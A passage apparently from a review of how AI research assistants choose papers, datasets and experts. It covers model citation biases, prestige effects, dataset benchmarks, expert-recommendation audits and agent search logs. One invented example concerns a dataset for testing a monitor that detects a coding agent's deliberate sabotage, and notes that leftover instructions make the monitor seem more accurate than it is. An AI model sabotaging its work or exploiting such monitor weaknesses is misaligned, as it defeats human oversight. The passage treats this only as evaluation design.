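The models also favoured much the same papers. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues made a preference map of 120 numbers, which show how much more or less often than chance the model cited each paper. The average correlation between two models' maps was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. A single component explained 68% to 73% of the variation across models, so one ranking of the papers accounts for most of their preferences. Models from different vendors agreed almost as closely (0.63 to 0.70) as models from the same vendor (0.77 to 0.83). When all eleven models saw the same paper in the same prompt, they all cited it 2.5% of the time. Independent models with the same overall citation rate would do so about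 five times in a million.

### What the models responded to

The researchers ran further experiments, mostly with GPT-5 mini, to find the source of these preferences. In one, they moved each title and abstract to a different record but left the surname, year and position in the list unchanged. The preference followed the text almost completely. Rewording the abstracts made little difference. For the four rewrites that changed the wording enough and kept the meaning, the new map correlated with the old one at 0.96 to 1.00. The content of the title and abstract explained about 89% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's map. The invented surname and year explained about 5%, mostly because of the surname, which carried no information.

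The models tended to favour papers on core methods over papers on applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was near the top of the range, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was near the bottom. A rough index, which counts words such as "teacher" and "logit" and subtracts the count of words such as "video" and "medical", correlated at 0.54 with the models' average map.

This preference may be reasonable. Every prompt gave the same broad topic, knowledge distillation or model compression, and it makes sense for a general review to cite a paper about the method before one that applies it to 3D images. For a brief about self-driving cars, the order should change. Because the experiment used only one topic, it can't show whether the models' preferences adapt to the request.

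### Experts on the same panels

To check whether any competent reader would favour the same papers as the models, eight researchers who knew the field completed 53 of the prompts, with the same panels and the same limit of ten. The top tenth of papers got 18.9% of the experts' choices, compared with 18.7% for random picks. On the same prompts, the models' figures ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts' lists shared about three papers with those of the most capable models, the number expected by chance, while those models shared about twice as many with each other. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the test could have missed a common preference among the experts only if it was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

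One of the eight experts completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the experiment mostly compares eleven models with a single reader. That expert's choices alone were also no more concentrated than random picks. The other seven experts' choices were only slightly more concentrated (31.4% against 29.8%), but they completed too few prompts to support a firm conclusion.

It is also odd that the experts' choices look random. They may reasonably think that most papers on such a broad topic are equally worth citing, but they may also have chosen carelessly, or passed over papers they had already seen several times in favor of others. A model can't avoid repeats this way, because it starts each prompt afresh. The comparison suggests that not every informed reader shares the models' preference, but it doesn't show that the experts chose better.

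The experts only selected papers, while the models had to write something that cited them. Some papers may be easier to fit into an argument, which could have made the models look more selective than they are. To test this, the researchers ran all eleven models again on the 53 prompts and asked only for a list of papers. The models' choices were still concentrated. The most-chosen tenth of papers received 22.9% to 34.5% of the selections, and some models now left more than 40 papers unselected. This rules out the writing task as the explanation for the gap between models and experts.

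### Why mixing vendors helps so little

A research group might hope to avoid a narrow reading list by using models from several vendors. But averaging over models only cancels the preferences they don't share. Suppose all the maps are equally strong and any two have a correlation of ρ. If each prompt goes to one of L models at random, the share of a single model's excess concentration that remains is

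1/L + (1 − 1/L)ρ

With eleven models and a correlation of 0.7, 73% of the excess would remain. Even an unlimited supply of such models would leave 70%.

The measured result was close to this. Two reading lists from the same model shared on average 0.50 more papers than chance would predict. When the lists came from an equal mix of all eleven models, the figure was 0.36, so mixing removed 28% of the excess. Alemohammad and colleagues then searched for the mixture that removed the most excess. On prompts not used in the search, the best mixture still left about 55%. It used only the three models with the least concentrated choices, and the best single model would have left 60%. Most of the reduction therefore came from dropping the models with the most concentrated choices, and little came from combining different models.

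Choosing papers at random would remove all of the excess concentration, so low concentration isn't a goal in itself. If a Claude model and a Gemini model both recommend a paper from the same list, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent recommendations.

### Seeing what others chose

The models in this experiment couldn't see each other's choices. In September 2026, Chupilkin tested what happens when they can, in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026). The test used the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published in 2025. Each of 1,000 agents, all fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, read every title and abstract in random order and chose any number of articles to read in full.

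The agents made their choices in ten communities of 100, one after another. In five communities, they saw how many earlier agents in their community had picked each article. In the other five they saw no such counts:

| | No counts | Counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Articles chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Articles chosen at least once, per community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Articles chosen at least once, all five communities | 90 | 73 |
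| Articles that drew 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The counts mostly reinforced preferences that the agents already had. The popularity rankings with and without counts were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.95), and one article was chosen by all 1,000 agents. But chance also played a part. When counts were visible, an article that led by ten percentage points among the first ten agents kept about three points of that lead among the other 90. Without counts, it kept almost none.

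Chupilkin tested this directly in a second experiment, with 20 articles of middling popularity and 20 new communities of ten agents, arranged in pairs. In one community of each pair, a random half of the articles started with five selections that no agent had made, and in the other community, the other half did. Agents chose an article 60.0% of the time when it had this head start and 14.5% of the time when it didn't.

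Shared preferences among the agents can't explain this result, because the same articles appear on both sides of the comparison. However, the difference combines two effects, since an article without a head start also lost attention to ten others that had one. The first agent in each community also saw ten articles with five selections and 104 with none, a sharper contrast than in most real popularity figures. The articles given a head start were neither especially popular nor especially unpopular, so the effect could be smaller for articles that are.

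An agent with an open brief could learn something from earlier choices if they were made by people who had read the papers. Here the genuine counts came from copies of the same model that had seen only the same abstracts, so they added almost nothing to what each agent could judge for itself. A team of research agents with a shared reading list may likewise converge on a few papers or a single method without having compared the alternatives. Hiding the list until each agent has made its own choice would avoid this problem.

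### Prestige

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the paper that best addressed the question. The models saw each paper's title and abstract. They also saw signs of its status, namely its venue, its citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices (a measure of how much their work is cited). When the researchers swapped the signs of status between high-status and low-status papers but kept the text fixed, 39.2% of the recommendations changed. The share was lowest for GPT-5.4 (22.4%) and highest for the small Llama 3.1 (63.2%).

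Some of those changes would have happened without the swap, because a model at its default settings can give different answers to the same question. The shares of recommendations by status are better evidence of the swap's effect. High-status papers made up 30% of the candidates and got 52.1% of the recommendations under their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. Random variation would have changed individual choices without lowering the high-status share so much.

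Adding signs of status to papers affected the models' choices less than removing them. In another version of the experiment, middling papers received inflated citation counts, elite affiliations and famous venues. The models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. With the strongest instruction, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of status in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so anyone who checked only the explanations would overestimate the improvement. A milder instruction seemed to make the three most capable models slightly more sensitive to status, though the increase was statistically significant only when their results were combined.

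In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence and the authors' institution almost none. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that scored researchers instead of papers. The journal a researcher had published in had 5.7 times as much influence as the researcher's institution. The study compared *Nature* with a little-known open-access journal, so the ratio would probably be smaller for more ordinary journals.

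Models also adjust their preference for a venue to the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models on pairs of papers with equivalent content but different venue names. The models chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health, but only 19% of the time for papers about computer vision. This is sensible if a venue's reputation indicates how carefully reviewers checked a paper. These designs can measure how much a model relies on status, but they can't show whether it relies on status too much unless the experimenter knows which papers are better. Khan and colleagues also found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources in similar ways, so visible venue names could make models agree for reasons unrelated to a paper's content.

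### Age and purpose

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people using 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. They removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time, and gave six models the surrounding text. Each model wrote a replacement sentence and named the same number of real papers to cite, without a fixed list to choose from. Another model labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

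People wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the six models. Where a person had cited a paper to disagree with it or improve on it, the models kept that purpose in only 35% to 51% of cases. Kim and colleagues found that researchers often get an idea from a paper's limitations, so an assistant that looks mainly for agreement could miss papers that would help with an open brief.

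The models also chose older papers than people did, and the gap was widest for contrasting citations, at 1.6 to 3.3 years. For supporting citations, models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose. Models rarely cited papers from the authors' own circle, whereas people often do.

Because the models had to name papers from memory, this design can't separate preference from recall. Older and more famous papers appear more often in training data, which makes them easier to recall. The conference papers all appeared after the models' training ended, so the models also couldn't have known some of the newest references. But the age gap for contrasting citations remained when Liu, Chen and colleagues looked only at cited papers old enough for every model to know, so missing knowledge can't fully explain it. Depending on the model, 18% to 60% of citations matched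 no record in a large bibliographic database, compared with 13% for people. The comparisons of age and fame exclude all unmatched citations.

When candidates come with dates, models may instead favor recent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven older models rank 100 web passages for each query, then added false dates and had them rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years. But they had given the oldest date, 1926, to the passage ranked first and the newest, 2025, to the one ranked last. The average could therefore only move forward, and any change in which passages made the top ten would look like a preference for recent ones. Repeating the test with the dates in reverse order would show how much of the shift came from a preference for recent dates.

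Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how publication year affects the choice of papers, because it assigned years at random. The year explained less than 2% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, although the assigned years ran only from 2017 to 2022. Whether an assistant returns old or new papers may therefore depend more on how it finds candidates than on a preference for certain publication years.

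### Confident wording and AI authorship

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how wording affects review scores, using 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each rewritten in a more confident and a more hesitant style. All six model reviewers gave the hesitant versions lower scores than the originals. The confident versions got higher scores than the originals from GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, lower scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and showed no significant difference with the other two. The study measured review scores rather than choices of what to read, but if the same penalty applies to abstracts, an assistant would tend to pass over authors who are candid about their doubts.

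There is conflicting evidence on how AI authorship affects which papers are chosen. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose which of two abstracts of the same paper belonged in a literature review. One was the original, and a model had written the other from the full text. GPT-4 chose its own version 77% of the time. However, human research assistants who didn't know the source also chose it 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may have written clearer abstracts. Laurito and colleagues call the result for papers inconclusive. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers preferred human-written abstracts that a model had edited, but only when they knew how each abstract had been written.

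*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a clearer split between models and people. Model reviewers scored papers written by models above matched papers written by humans. In the 15 pairs where the model reviewers most favoured the model's paper, human annotators preferred the human's paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model's in 33.3%. People and models probably agree more often on the other pairs, where the models' preference was weaker.

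An extension of the citation experiment had the opposite result. Alemohammad and colleagues had eight of the models choose papers over twelve rounds, and added the papers the models wrote to the pool each round. By the last round, the models cited a real paper 63% of the times they saw one, but a generated paper only about 30% of the time. However, the generated papers were short reviews and position pieces, so the models may have preferred original research regardless of who wrote it.

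### What agreement between models means

Models may agree on a paper because it is good, or because similar training gave them the same bias. Experimenters can't tell which from a list of candidates unless they know which papers are better. Disagreement is easier to interpret. Thelwall (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* that one model gave relatively high scores to articles on genes and viruses and low ones to articles on patients and students, which could reflect real differences in quality. But a second model rated machine-learning research relatively higher than the first did, so at least one of them must be biased.

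Models can recognise large differences in quality. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), they reliably separated stronger from weaker economics papers using the text alone, but those papers ranged from published articles to AI-generated submissions. Alemohammad and colleagues' 120 papers were all moderately cited, and Chupilkin's 114 articles had all passed review at the same journal. When candidates are this close in quality, a shared bias can more easily determine which ones the models choose.

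The agents' choices in Chupilkin's experiment correlated only weakly with the articles' citations (0.29 when counts were not shown) and almost not at all with their downloads (0.04). These correlations are a poor test of the agents' judgment, because the articles were at most about 20 months old and citations measure attention as well as quality.

After a correction for noise, the correlation between models' citation rates was 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for generated ones. The models may have learned the reputation of the real papers in training and recognised each one by its ideas, even after rewording. If they had shared a general standard for good abstracts, they should also have agreed on the generated papers, which were in no model's training data. But the gap could also arise because the generated papers were all general pieces on one topic, and so probably differed less in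 closeness to the core method, the quality that the models seemed to favour.

Even agreement based on good judgment has a drawback when a brief is open-ended. If a problem has several possible solutions, ten assistants that all choose the same excellent papers will support work on only one of them.

Kim and colleagues' labels would allow a more direct test of whether the agreement reflects judgment or bias. An experimenter could give several models the candidate papers from each project, without authors, venues or citation counts, and ask them to choose ten for the project's research question. Agreement would suggest good judgment if most models chose mainly papers the researchers had found useful, and shared bias if the models agreed just as strongly on papers the researchers had rejected.

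## Choosing datasets and experts

The biomedical brief asked for a dataset and a person to consult as well as ten papers. Datasets and experts need their own tests, because relevance to the topic is even weaker evidence of a good choice for them than for papers. A dataset has to measure what the project is about, have a licence that allows the intended use, and be free of flaws that would spoil the results. An expert has to know the specific question, reply when asked, and offer something that the papers and other advisers don't. A team may also work with the wrong dataset for weeks before noticing, whereas a reader can abandon an unhelpful paper in ten minutes.

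Researchers have tested how assistants choose datasets and experts much less than how they choose papers. Several benchmarks cover dataset search, but most of their requests describe the data wanted, which supplies a criterion for choosing. Audits of expert recommendation mostly check whether a name belongs to a real researcher in the right field. None of the studies below gives an assistant an open brief and then checks whether the dataset or person it suggested helped the project.

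### Requests and answer keys for datasets

Dataset search was already a research field of its own when Chapman, Simperl and colleagues surveyed it in *Dataset search* (2019). In 2023, Viswanathan and colleagues introduced DataFinder, an early system that recommended datasets to researchers from a written description of a project. *DSEBench* added requests that combine a query with example datasets, and its 2025 paper describes it as the first public test of that combination.

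Two tests from 2026 build their answer keys in different ways. *Scientific Data Skills* (2026) chose datasets from six sciences and wrote two requests for each, at different levels of detail, without identifying the dataset. Human reviewers removed 16 of the 120 requests as ambiguous, leaving 104 with one correct dataset each. A single correct answer makes scoring easy, but this method only works if no other dataset meets the need equally well.

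*Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) has a much larger test, with 21,272 requests and 8,058 candidate NASA datasets. A language model wrote the requests from the abstracts of published papers, beginning each with "I want to". The correct answers are the datasets each paper cited, about two per request on average. The requests state an aim instead of describing the data, so they come closer to an open brief. However, an abstract may reveal which measurements the researchers used. Like other answer keys based on citations, this one also counts a dataset as wrong if the paper didn't cite it, even if it would have served just as well. Because the test uses the most cited papers, it may also favour datasets that were already popular.

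### Matching a description and proving useful

A dataset can fit its description and still be of little use. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured both fit and usefulness in *DatasetResearch*. They collected 208 real datasets for language tasks such as translation, classification and question answering. For each one, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a request that described the task and the form of the data but didn't name the dataset. A search agent had to find a substitute, because downloading the original datasets requires their owners' approval.

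For the first score, o3 described the dataset that the agent found and rated the description's similarity to that of the original from 0 to 10 on six features, such as the task, the inputs and the outputs. To measure the new dataset's usefulness, the second score, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on it and tested the model on the original. They then divided the result by that of the same model trained on the original, so a score of 50% means that training on the new dataset produced half the performance.

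Some agents searched for existing data, while o3 wrote 500 new examples for each request, either from the request alone or with one real example to copy:

| Source of the data | Match to description (0–10) | Usefulness, 51 knowledge tasks | Usefulness, 157 reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training data | | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, searching | 5.52 | 12.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o, searching | 5.71 | 41.9% | 27.5% |
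| o3, writing from the request | 8.57 | 37.9% | 67.3% |
| o3, writing with one example | 8.69 | 39.0% | 72.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, used as search agents, found datasets that matched the descriptions almost equally well. On knowledge tasks, though, GPT-4o's datasets were more than three times as useful as GPT-4o mini's, which barely improved on no training. A test that only compared descriptions would have missed nearly all of this difference. It would also have ranked o3's datasets far above GPT-4o's on knowledge tasks, even though o3's were slightly less useful.

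Another problem with the description scores is that o3 wrote the requests, described the datasets, graded the matches and produced some of the data. Li and colleagues argue that using one model for both sets of descriptions reduces bias, but it could also favour data that o3 wrote.

The usefulness scores are more convincing, but they only cover data used to train models. Generated examples can teach a small model how to reason through a legal question, but they aren't observations, so researchers who need to know how patients responded to a drug still have to find real records.

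Li and colleagues also picked the 20 requests on which GPT-4o's datasets had been least useful and gave them to commercial deep research systems. OpenAI's did best of these, scoring 22%, while data generated by o3 scored nearly 50%. Choosing GPT-4o's worst cases makes every other system look better by comparison. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform, but the method would work just as well today.

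### Access and hidden flaws

Equally relevant datasets can also differ in accessibility. In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore". Both agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could return up to three datasets per query. One searched the open web, while the other searched Google Dataset Search, an index of 90 million datasets whose publishers have added machine-readable descriptions. The researchers work at Google, which runs both search engines.

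| | Open web | Dataset index |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 56 | 40 |
| Datasets returned | 164 | 112 |
| Highly relevant | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Page offers machine-readable data | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Passes all three checks | 28.0% (46) | 46.4% (52) |

Gemini also graded the results, and people graded the 31% of pages that the grading software couldn't read. The two agents were equally good at finding relevant pages, but the web agent more often returned an article about the data or a portal that required another search. Fewer than half of the highly relevant results on the open web passed the other two checks.

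The strictest measure somewhat exaggerates the index's advantage. To pass the third check, a page had to be a catalogue entry with details such as the data's origin. A plain data file didn't qualify, even if an agent could use it immediately. The index consists largely of catalogue entries. In absolute numbers, it produced only six more fully usable datasets than the web did, and it left 18 queries unanswered. Chen, Alrashed and colleagues suggest that an assistant could search the index first and fall back on the web. None of the three checks scored the licence separately, although a team can't use a dataset whose terms forbid its project.

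Flaws are harder to check, because a dataset's description page rarely reveals them. In *DCA-Bench*, Huang, Yu and colleagues present a benchmark for agents that look for problems such as wrong labels, poor documentation and outdated content. They note that these problems are often too subtle for rule-based programs to detect. An assistant that recommends a dataset from its summary alone leaves the user to find them.

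People don't check everything either. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces* that people screen datasets using whatever signs are easy to see, and look more closely when a doubt could affect their task. People still had to check datasets when a language model helped them, but different checks became easiest, so they directed their effort differently. A fair test of an assistant should therefore look at which checks it made as well as which dataset it chose.

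A project may also need several datasets that work together. *FINALLY* (2026), a system that recommends datasets for research on recommender systems, distinguishes the suitability of each dataset from the properties of the whole set. Scores for individual datasets can't measure how varied the set is, which matters because the choice of datasets can change an experiment's conclusions. Three excellent but similar datasets may therefore be a worse choice than three more varied ones.

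### Audits of recommended experts

When a user asks for an expert, a model can invent one. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested whether models could list a researcher's coauthors. In one reply, a model listed five names as "an example answer based on a hypothetical search" and advised the user to verify them. The models did better for highly cited researchers, who are also the easiest to find without help.

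Three audits, all called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, have tested recommendations of scholars more broadly. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models for experts in physics. The models generally named real scientists but were less accurate when the request specified a field, a period or a career stage. They favoured senior, productive and highly cited scholars, reproduced the field's male majority, and named too many White scientists and too few Asian ones. The audits infer gender and ethnicity from names, so the findings on both describe how others might perceive the scholars.

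Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) extended the audit to 22 models, which they queried twice a day for a month. They counted a name as real if it matched an author in the American Physical Society's publication records, even if several people shared that name. An invented person with a common name could therefore pass. They point out that a recommended expert's being real is only a minimum requirement, because publication counts are weak evidence that someone can help with a particular need.

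They then tried several changes that a user could make. Raising the randomness of the output made the lists less stable but didn't bring in a wider range of scholars, so asking again is a poor way to get a different view. Asking for a balance of men and women made the lists more varied, but fewer of the names matched real physicists. With web search, the share of real names from two Gemini models stayed high or rose slightly, while the variety of genders and ethnicities fell. Search may therefore help with invented names, but it can narrow the choice to people who are prominent online.

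The third and largest audit, by Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), covers 43 models and six disciplines with 928,800 queries. Each prompt gave the model a role and a country, such as a PhD student in Japan looking for an adviser, and asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a subfield. The researchers checked each name against records of 6.7 million scholars, then checked the scholar's field, career stage and country.

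Asking the models for ten names instead of one lowered the share of scholars in the right field by about 42 percentage points and the share in the right country by about 22. The models could keep producing plausible names but applied the conditions less reliably. For someone with an open-ended task, one well-checked name may be more useful than ten.

Recommended scholars matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points more often when the request was for senior professors than when it was for junior ones. This fits the bias towards senior scholars in the first audit, but the definition of "junior" may explain part of the gap. Scholars counted as junior only if they had first published within the previous ten years, and many new professors started publishing early in their doctorates.

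The share of scholars who worked in the country named in the prompt also varied by country. It was about 18 points higher for Japan than for Germany, and about 30 points lower for Ecuador. However, the country named was that of the person asking, and the prompt never said that the expert had to work there. An Ecuadorian student may well want an adviser abroad, so this result partly measures agreement with the test's assumption that the expert should be local. Results were almost the same on every measure whether the prompt came from a student or from a director who wanted to hire.

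The models in this audit answered from memory, and most are old or small by current standards. An assistant with current search tools could look up someone's publications and employer, so it should make fewer of these errors. The audits don't measure whether such an assistant would choose someone who could help.

### Who counts as the right person

Peer review records show which experts editors matched to particular papers. *OmniReview* (2026) links 202,756 review records from the publisher Frontiers to the profiles of almost 2.3 million candidates, of whom 150,287 had reviewed before. It treats a person as suitable if they reviewed the paper or if their publications match its subject, and it describes both as proxies. Unlike a publication list, a review record shows that the person was reachable and agreed to help. But the editor may have chosen that reviewer only after better-qualified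 people declined, and most suitable candidates never received an invitation.

Another option is to have researchers read specific papers and rate how well they could judge each one. These ratings concern a particular question rather than a whole field, so they are closer to what a brief needs. But they depend on how honestly and accurately people assess themselves, and they don't show whether someone has time to help or would add anything new. *OmniReview* contains no such ratings.

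The PreScience forecasting benchmark tests whether systems can predict a team's collaborators as well as the earlier papers it will build on. The correct collaborators are the people who go on to write the future paper together. Ajith and colleagues note that most earlier work on predicting collaborators uses graphs, with researchers as points and their connections as links. Existing links are a sensible basis for a forecast, since people often work with someone they already know. But a team doesn't need an assistant to suggest a colleague from its own laboratory. The most useful adviser may be someone the team has never met, and that suggestion would be marked wrong if it were checked against actual collaborations.

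### Does a strong record predict a good next paper?

An assistant could also choose what to read based on who wrote it. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool released in November 2026 that ranks new papers by topical relevance and their authors' reputations. A paper gains credit if one of its authors appears in a catalogue of leading AI researchers and an affiliation or previous coauthor confirms the match. The idea is that established researchers choose problems well and have reputations to protect, so their new papers deserve attention as soon as they appear.

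To test this, they fixed their methods before looking up the citations of 10,386 papers from September and October 2026. They counted a paper as a "hit" if its citations ranked in the top tenth for its month. Of the 301 papers with a confirmed catalogue author, 22.6% were hits, compared with 11.5% of papers from the same months with teams of similar size, a ratio of 1.97 (95% interval 1.64 to 2.37). A strong record therefore predicted early citations, but papers without such an author still made up 91.4% of all hits.

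Citations are a rough measure of quality, especially this early. When Chen, Wang and colleagues counted them on 22 November, 64% of the September papers and 80% of the October papers had none, so very few citations separated a hit from a miss. Famous authors also attract readers regardless of a paper's merits. The ratio was still 1.83 when only citations from other people at other institutions counted, so self-citation can't explain it, but fame could.

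The researchers argue that fame does not explain the whole difference, citing papers where an author's name matched the catalogue but nothing confirmed the identity. Readers see the same names on these papers, yet the ratio was only 1.37. However, readers in the field often know which person is meant, or recognise the laboratory, so fame could still explain much of the difference. Acceptance at a leading conference or journal depends less on attention, but the result for that measure was inconclusive, with a ratio of 0.91 and an interval from 0.44 to 1.87.

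Further results suggest that the type of record matters. In a later check on the same months, the researchers added more people to the catalogue, including many from a 2026 ranking of highly cited AI researchers. This raised the number of papers with a confirmed author from 585 to 1,522 but lowered the ratio from 1.95 to 1.43. Papers whose only catalogue authors came from the 2026 ranking were hardly more likely than others to be hits (1.05, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.41). Papers by people who had worked with a catalogue author did no better than papers by people who had worked with randomly chosen researchers who published about as much.

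The effect on reading lists was small. For papers from May to August, using authors' records raised the share of hits in each month's top tenth from 19.5% to 23.3%. In September and October the gain was only 1.1 percentage points, and the interval included zero. The ranking also kept only 73% of the hits by newcomers that a ranking by relevance alone had found, below the researchers' 80% minimum. In lists of fifty drawn from over a year of papers, it replaced about half the entries. Because the ranking changes so much of a list for so little gain, it is best used to choose between papers that look equally relevant.

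The assumption therefore holds weakly, on average, when success is measured by attention. The study didn't test whether someone with a strong record would give good advice on a specific problem. If an assistant already favours well-known papers, giving extra weight to well-known authors would strengthen that bias.

### Scoring one dataset and one expert

Suppose an AI-safety team asks whether a monitor that reads a coding agent's log can tell deliberate sabotage from an honest mistake. An assistant suggests a collection of 2,000 logs, labelled "sabotage" or "clean", and a researcher who works on monitoring. In this invented example, a scorer might record the following:

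| Suggestion | Check | What the scorer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Right measurement | It has sabotage and clean logs, but none with honest mistakes | Partial |
| Dataset | Access and licence | Anyone can download it, and the licence allows research | Pass |
| Dataset | Flaws | Every sabotage log still contains the instruction to commit sabotage | Fail, but repairable |
| Dataset | Use | A keyword search catches 95% of the sabotage, but only 20% once the instruction is gone | Useful after repair |
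| Expert | Identity | One researcher has this name and works at the stated university | Pass |
| Expert | Specific knowledge | Two of the researcher's papers compare sabotage with ordinary bugs | Pass |
| Expert | Reachability | The researcher replies within a week and agrees to a short call | Pass |
| Expert | New view | The researcher suggests taking honest mistakes from old code reviews, which no paper on the list mentions | Pass |

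The dataset's description would match the request well because it mentions agents, logs and sabotage. Only someone who opened the files would discover that a monitor could score highly by looking for one sentence. A single total score would also be misleading, because free access doesn't make up for a missing category of data. The expert's suggestion supplies that category, so the two sources are more useful together than alone.

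The expert's last two checks are the hardest to run at scale. An automated test that wrote to hundreds of researchers would waste their time, and few would answer the second round. An evaluator could instead recruit a panel of researchers who agree in advance to answer short questions, and have the assistant choose among them. This would show whether the assistant can recognise who knows about the specific question and who would add something new. It would not show whether the assistant can judge who is reachable, because everyone on the panel has already agreed to reply.

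## Search logs, audits and case studies of research assistants

The tests described so far use requests that an evaluator wrote or reconstructed. Observing assistants at work shows real requests, real costs and mistakes that no benchmark designer thought to test for. However, nobody knows the best available source for each request, so an observer can see that an assistant relied on a weak page but not whether a much better one existed. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by giving a sample of the same requests to several other assistants and asking experts to judge everything they return, but they would still miss any source that none of the assistants found.

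### Fourteen million search requests

The largest of these studies, *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), analysed the logs of DeepResearchGym, a free search service that outside developers can connect to their agents. The service received 14.44 million requests between June and December 2025. The logs include each query, its time and the number of documents the agent requested, but not which model sent the query, what the user wanted or whether the search succeeded.

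Ning and colleagues first had to group the queries by research task. Studies of human searchers often start a new session after a 30-minute pause, but agents can send queries for several tasks at once. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 nano judge whether pairs of queries from the same internet address belonged to one task. They trained a small classifier on about 200,000 such pairs, and it matched 94% of the judgments held back for testing. For each query in the log, the classifier chose the session that the query best continued, or started a new one if none fitted or more than ten minutes had passed. This produced 3.97 million sessions, almost half of which had only one query.

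GPT-5 nano then labelled the intent of about 113,000 sessions of two to ten queries each. It classed 88.6% as fact-seeking ("Who owns Handi-Snacks?"), 4.0% as how-to and 7.4% as reasoning ("Does advertising help or harm us?"). Open briefs would mostly fall in the reasoning group, so the overall averages are weak evidence about them.

The requests may also not reflect ordinary use. They came from only 558 addresses, an average of about 7,100 sessions each. One address can serve many people, but much of the traffic probably came from developers training or testing agents. Ning and colleagues compared a million of the queries with four well-known benchmarks and found that less than 0.4% were similar. This rules out heavy use of those four benchmarks, but developers also use many other question sets.

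### How agents change their queries

GPT-5 nano also labelled how each query differed from the one before. A second model gave the same label in 95% of 2,000 test cases, though two models can make the same mistake. In the table, shared results are the documents that both queries returned, as a share of all the documents that either returned:

| Change | Example | Share of changes | Shared results |
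|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Broader | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Sideways | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeat | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.2% | 78.2% |

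Agents rarely broadened a query, and when they did, they narrowed it again immediately nearly half the time. In reasoning sessions, 47.6% of query changes were sideways and 18.2% were repeats. Repeats were more common in fact-seeking sessions, at 33.7%, and reached 42.7% by the ninth step.

If each query returns ten documents, a repeat, at 78% overlap, brings in about one new document, while a sideways move brings in eight or nine. The median time between queries was 6 seconds for a repeat and 14 seconds for a sideways move, so moving sideways yields roughly three times as many new documents per second. Under the patch model, a run of repeats looks like staying too long in one patch. But new documents aren't always useful, and some repeats may have been attempts to check an answer. Ning and colleagues can't tell these cases apart without knowing which searches succeeded, so they suggest repetition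 only as a possible signal that an agent should try something else.

The service lets agents request between 1 and 100 results, but only 1.35% of sessions used more than one value, probably because most developers had fixed the number in advance. An agent that always requests five results can't look further down a promising list, so it may miss some sources because of that fixed limit rather than its judgment.

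### Whether new search terms come from the evidence

An agent that learns from the documents it finds should start using words from them in its queries. To measure this, Ning and colleagues took the words that each query added to the previous one and calculated the share that appeared in documents the agent had already received. The logs don't include the documents, but the service searches a fixed copy of the web, so the researchers could recover them by rerunning the queries.

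In the Durban example, the second query adds "average", "temperature" and "2025". If earlier results contained the first two words but not the third, the score would be 2/3. The score averaged 54.4% over all changes, or 48.5% when only the latest results counted. It was highest for narrower queries (78.4%) and lowest for repeats (20.9%).

The scoring rule partly explains the low figure for repeats. A change that adds no new words scores zero, even though there is nothing to trace, and repeats often only drop or reorder words. This also lowers the overall average, so the share must be higher than 54.4% among queries that did add words. But long web pages contain many common words, so some matches would occur by chance. A comparison with documents from unrelated sessions would show how many.

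Even a match that isn't due to chance doesn't prove that the agent took the word from the document, because the agent may already have known it. The measure is more useful for choosing which searches to inspect. An agent that keeps adding terms that don't appear in its results may be drawing on its training, as Wen and colleagues' agents seemed to do with incomplete questions.

### Failure to find and failure to read

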